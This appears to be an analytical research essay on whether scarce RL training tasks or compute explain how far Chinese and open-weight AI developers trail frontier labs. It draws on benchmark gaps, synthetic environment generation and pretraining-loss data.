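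A model can write a task that it usually fails because it can start from the answer. For example, it could create 500 invoices, hide three duplicates among them and record their numbers. The verifier then needs only a few lines of code to check whether those three were flagged, while the model attempting the task has to find them among the 500. Planted bugs work the same way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in only 36% of its attempts at a large sample of Yang and colleagues' tasks, even though the solution to each was the code from before the bug was added.

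Long tasks widen this difference. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time, but the verifier may need to inspect only the final records, however many steps led to them.

Rare successes are enough for training if the model makes enough attempts. Jiang and colleagues included 220 environments in which Qwen3.8-27B had failed all eight earlier attempts. During RL, it solved 48 of them at least once.

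Having a model write environments and verifiers works only if the model has the answer or a program can measure the result. A model that plants a duplicate invoice has the answer, but it cannot build a task this way around a research question that nobody has solved. It can write a rubric for a legal strategy, but the rubric will be only as good as the model's knowledge of the law.

The usual safeguards also limit how hard the tasks can be. Wu, Yang and colleagues discard any task whose written solution fails, and Yang, Xu and colleagues require an agent to complete each task before they accept it. Both rules remove broken tasks, but they also remove valid tasks that the generator cannot solve even with its inside knowledge. *AutoGym* (2026) specifies the valid solutions and the checks before building the environment, and criticises earlier systems for typically writing a task before establishing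 that a valid solution exists.

### What the generated tasks lack

It is hard to tell whether an unsolved task is difficult or broken. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both failed almost a third of the Agent World Model tasks. If bugs block 14% of the tasks, they could explain nearly half of those failures.

Jiang and colleagues investigated such failures. Of 4,662 environments that had passed their automatic checks, 1,324 were never solved in eight attempts. About half of these had a verifier that required something the instructions never asked for, and another quarter had missing or inconsistent records or tools. The remaining quarter were sound but too hard. The faulty verifiers had passed the checks because the reference solutions contained the unstated details.

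A model traced the faults to 33 causes, most of which affected many environments. Fixing these causes raised the share of solvable environments from 71.6% to 88.3%. Models can therefore find and fix many faults like those OpenAI's engineers found in SWE-bench Verified.

But the investigation covered only environments in which every attempt failed. A verifier that accepts bad work produces successes, so this method would not find it. As an earlier safeguard, Jiang and colleagues removed steps from the reference solution one at a time and checked that the verifier detected each omission. This catches missing steps, but not necessarily a mistake that the builder never considered, such as sending the right email to the wrong client. Human review is still valuable for such cases, especially in fields where the generator has little information about how people work.

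Generated tasks also tend to be less varied than real ones. Jiang and colleagues replaced the goals they had taken from real business procedures with goals written by a model, keeping the total at 3,471. The number of goals that involved creating a record rose from 51 to 371, and the number that involved deleting or archiving a row rose from 11 to 332. The number that involved replying to helpdesk requests fell from 302 to 34. A model trained on the generated goals scored 27.3% on AutomationBench, compared with 30.3% for one trained on the real goals. Each result came from a single training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

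Generated tasks may leave out some useful behaviour altogether, and making thousands more of the same kind would not correct this. Every one of Jiang and colleagues' tasks asks the model to change something, so the model is never rewarded for declining. After imitation training, their two weaker models became 5 to 8 points worse at recognising when they should not call a tool. Wang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model also got worse on a similar test.

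### Does this help leaders or followers?

Generated environments give followers a cheap way to start. Wang and colleagues' 1,000 environments would cost about $570 to generate, roughly what a vendor charges for a single task. The generated tasks are not equivalent to purchased ones, but a follower can afford to discard most of them. It can also download the SWE-rebench tasks and the code for most of these pipelines. On Prime Intellect's Environments Hub, anyone can publish environments and use other people's.

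Developers that trail in compute no longer need a leading developer's model to write environments. Yang, Xu and colleagues used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to build their environments and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to produce the rollouts, both of which come from Chinese developers.

Leaders can use the same public pipelines with better models. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at writing the environment code 99% of the time, and the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 77% of the time. A reviewing model found bugs in 89% of Claude's environments and in all of Qwen's. Followers can also use Claude for this, but they can't use the leaders' unreleased models.

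Leaders also have more compute for testing environments, which can cost much more than writing them. At $0.50 per rollout, Jiang and colleagues' eight rollouts in each environment would cost $4, seven times what Agent World Model spent on writing one.

The two-input model gives a rough estimate of the effect. Assuming an elasticity of one, a leader with ten times the follower's compute and twice its tasks was 13 months ahead. Suppose the follower doubles its tasks by generating new ones, each worth 65% of a real one, as He, Chen and colleagues estimate. The lead shrinks to about 11 months if the leader generates none, but grows to 17 months if the leader uses its larger compute budget to generate ten times as many as the follower.

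If developers could generate unlimited tasks as good as real ones, the leader would regain the full 20-month lead that its tenfold compute advantage implies. Followers would have far better environments than they have now, but the shortage would no longer hold the leader back.

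## Do the measured gaps between leaders and followers fit the argument?

If tasks are the scarce input and followers can get them, followers should come closest to leaders where good tasks are easy to make. The capability gap should be small in mathematics and standard coding, where programs can check the answers and much of the material is public. It should be wider in office work and long projects, where experts write the tasks and developers keep them private. If chips are the scarce input, the gap should be about equally wide in every kind of work and grow with the ratio of leaders' compute to followers' compute.

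### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed the frontier on this scale by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, estimate that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models by an average of 4 months from January to May 2026. An October 2025 analysis had put that lag at 3 months.

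These figures are less precise than they look. The average gap in 2026 was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months. The same gap is therefore four, seven or eight and a half months, depending on the conversion.

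Converting a gap in scores into months is difficult because scores rise in jumps, as new models are released. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes dating a follower's model by the leading model that scores just above it, by the one just below it, or by smooth lines fitted to both sides' scores, and prefers the lines. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Kimi was therefore five months behind Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight months behind GPT-5.

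The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier.

Gaps sound much smaller when stated as percentages. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May. Stanford's AI Index had already put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026), and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put it at about 3% in October. But a gap of a few percent can still mean many months of work, since 8 ECI points are only about 5% of GPT-5.5's score.

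In December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis's index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On a different index, Moonshot took 93 days to reach the level of an American closed model.

### Does the lag follow the compute ratio?

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI tentatively thinks that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers has changed little over the years, and that this is why the capability gap has stayed about the same. This fits the view that compute sets the capability gap. But if the ratio between the two sides' stocks of tasks also stayed about the same, a shortage of tasks would produce the same steady lag. A better test will come if American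 data centres widen the compute gap over the next two or three years, as Epoch AI thinks they could.

Another test is whether the lag is shorter than a ten-fold compute ratio would imply. In the two-input model, a lag of $m$ months means that the leader has $g^{m/12}$ times the follower's effective input, where $g$ is the factor by which effective input grows each year.

| Growth per year | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 8 months |
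|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 16-fold | 2.5 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 60-fold | 3.9 | 10.9 | 15.3 |

With four-fold or 16-fold growth, followers that lag by seven months perform as if their compute disadvantage were much smaller than ten-fold. Scarce tasks, copied methods or training on leaders' outputs could explain that. With 60-fold growth, the top of MIRI's range for catching up, a ten-fold compute ratio would fully account for the lag. The length of the lag alone therefore cannot show whether scarce tasks narrow the gap.

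The table covers individual models and uses Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute, in units of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140.8 |
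| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

xAI apparently used over seven times as much compute as OpenAI and got a slightly weaker model. Moonshot matched Grok 4 half a year later with about an 86th of the compute. Better methods explain some of that saving, and Epoch AI suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. Still, something other than chips must have held xAI back. It may have been tasks, but it could equally have been methods or pretraining data.

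OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is some evidence against the view that leaders win through better tasks. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B used almost the same training compute, came out eleven days earlier and scored five points higher. But the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, and OpenAI may not have used its best tasks to train a model it was giving away.

Leaders' training runs may also be smaller than outsiders assume. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations each, often far less. Each of those models therefore used at most 17 times Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. If so, a leader's larger budget may matter less in the final training run than in the experiments before it, where a shortage of RL tasks is only one of many limits.

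The French developer Mistral lagged even though nothing barred it from buying American tasks. Its Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, had an ECI of about 135. DeepSeek's R1 had scored 139 in January, and OpenAI's o3, released three weeks before Mistral's model, scored 147. Access to the leaders' suppliers was evidently not enough for Mistral to keep up, though the result is old and Mistral may not have tried to buy many tasks.

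### Are the gaps uneven in the way the argument predicts?

Gaps do differ between kinds of work, though not quite in the predicted order.

| Kind of work | Can a program check it? | Measured gap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding as an agent | Yes | None on one ranking |
| Very hard mathematics | Yes | About 7 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | Yes | 4 to 7 months |
| Long cybersecurity tasks | Yes, in costly environments | Somewhat longer |
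| Developing software exploits | Yes | 32.2% against 76.2% |
| Simulated office workflows | Mostly | None in one comparison |

Coding fits the argument best. ChinaTechNews reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding by July 2026. Public code supplies many tasks with tests, and Chinese developers have built tens of thousands of containers from it.

Mathematics fits the argument less well. Answers are very easy to check, yet Aigazine reported in March 2026 that Chinese open models were about seven months behind on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly unpublished. The gap was larger on the harder problems. An easy-to-run verifier is evidently not enough when writing the problems takes rare expertise, or when a model needs many rollouts to solve one. In the second case, chips would be the limit.

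Import AI (2026) describes cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 70 tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2 scored closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. AISI put the lag of recent open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was a little longer on simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack. That would fit the argument that environments for long tasks are hard to build, but long rollouts also use more compute, which could also explain the longer lag.

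The argument predicts a wide gap in office work, but the little evidence available points the other way. In the CompoWorld experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat Claude Opus 4.6 on simulated office workflows. However, Claude Opus 4.6 was older and no longer Anthropic's best model. Simulated workflows also have a final state that a program can inspect. None of the tests in the table covers paid professional work, such as drafting a contract for a client, which would be a much better test of whether private, expert-made tasks protect a lead.

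#### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Some analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst took the model as a sign that Z.ai's success had not been a one-off.

CAISI and AISI then tested K3 on public and private cybersecurity benchmarks. One benchmark, ExploitBench, gives a model a known vulnerability and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. K3 did not run arbitrary code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the leading American models did so in 20. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the scores measure what those models can do rather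 than what the public can get from them.

A program can check whether an attack worked, so difficulty of checking doesn't explain this gap. A shortage of suitable environments might explain it, because Moonshot may have trained K3 on a lot of ordinary software work and very little exploit development. If so, followers would be strong where they have built or bought training tasks and weak elsewhere.

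K3 does not prove that dedicated coding environments produce strong coding models. It has 2.8 trillion weights, so its size may account for much of its ability. Separating these causes would require comparing K3 with the same model trained without its coding environments. SemiAnalysis believes that purchased environments improved the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, but it gave no comparison either.

Some better evidence suggests that models improve most on the kinds of work they are trained on. Epoch AI found that when developers began to use more RL and let models reason at length, progress sped up on several measures but not on one built from WeirdML V2. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that RL training has not focused on this kind of setup. If so, even leaders with plenty of compute gain less on work when they lack suitable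 training tasks for it.

### What else could explain the pattern?

Followers may train their models to do well on well-known benchmarks. That could explain why CAISI measured a lag of eight months while Epoch AI's average for open models was four, although CAISI tested one model and Epoch AI followed the best open model over several months. A commenter in the forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* read CAISI's result as a sign that DeepSeek had tuned its model to public benchmarks, but also offered a less charitable reading, that American models do best on tests that only the American government can run.

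Tuning to a benchmark is hard to tell apart from having a good stock of training tasks. A developer that builds 2,000 environments resembling a popular benchmark adds to its stock and also tunes to the test. Mercor's experiment with Qwen may have this problem.

**Training on leaders' outputs** is a stronger rival explanation, because it also predicts uneven gaps. In Epoch AI's results, a smaller Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained on outputs of DeepSeek's R1, scored 97% as high as R1 on MATH, a fairly easy test by current standards, 91% as high on the harder contest problems of AIME, and 87% as high on difficult science questions. A follower that relied on imitation would therefore score almost as well as the leader on routine problems and fall behind on hard ones, much as the Chinese models did on FrontierMath.

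Followers may have had plenty of output from leading models to train on. About 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of R1's ability, and Epoch AI notes that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from interactions with Claude. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training on Anthropic's outputs, and The Decoder sees K3's weak cybersecurity results as support for the accusation. Claude's public versions have safeguards against exploit development, so they would supply few successful attacks to imitate. A developer that lacked reinforcement-learning environments for exploit development would also get weak results, so the test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

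**The gaps above leave out models that leaders hold back**, because they compare only models that outsiders can test. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November one scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. So the true gap is wider than the measured one. Holding models back also keeps followers from training on those models' outputs, so if leaders do it more often, followers will depend more on their own environments.

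### How much of the lead can come from RL?

Newly published data let us separate RL from pretraining to some extent. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before RL begins, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026) published the losses for OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November, and Kaplan (2026) answered with those for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

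| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of that gain to RL. GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

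RL could have produced most of a leader's advantage in those years. The tasks contributed only part of that advantage, because o1 and o3 also reason at length before they answer, which takes compute.

The timing also supports the RL explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, whereas Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether large-scale RL caused both speed-ups, though others attribute Anthropic's to coding agents that help its researchers. If RL caused both, even a developer near the frontier with a lot of compute had to wait until it could do RL well.

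*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR report by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), calculates that OpenAI's loss fell at a rate of about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though this is less clear.

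Loss doesn't convert neatly into capability, so the new trend in loss doesn't show that pretraining now accounts for most of the leaders' progress. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. At that rate, nine months of the new trend would have added about 40 points, but the frontier normally gains 10 or 11 in that time. METR found no matching acceleration in the ECI or in its own capability index.

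In an unfinished note, three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that the balance between this skill and pretraining has varied over time in OpenAI's models. If they are right, pretraining has recently supplied more of OpenAI's progress and the use of longer outputs, which RL teaches, has supplied less, because total progress stayed on trend while gains from pretraining sped up. RL tasks could then explain a smaller share of the lead that OpenAI has built since February than of the lead it had in 2025.

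*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation of the acceleration, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of research at once. On this view, OpenAI was unusually easy to keep up with in 2024 and 2025 because it was not getting the full benefit of its chips in pretraining. A lag measured in those years would understate the lead that a ten-fold compute advantage can give.

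Pretraining can also improve without more chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of data and methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of McCandlish's upper figure, so the proportions may differ at the frontier. Still, a leader's advantage in pretraining could come partly from careful data work, which is different from building environments.

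The evidence doesn't include the followers' pretraining loss. If DeepSeek or Moonshot measured this loss on the same text that a leader uses, we could see how much of the gap exists before RL begins.
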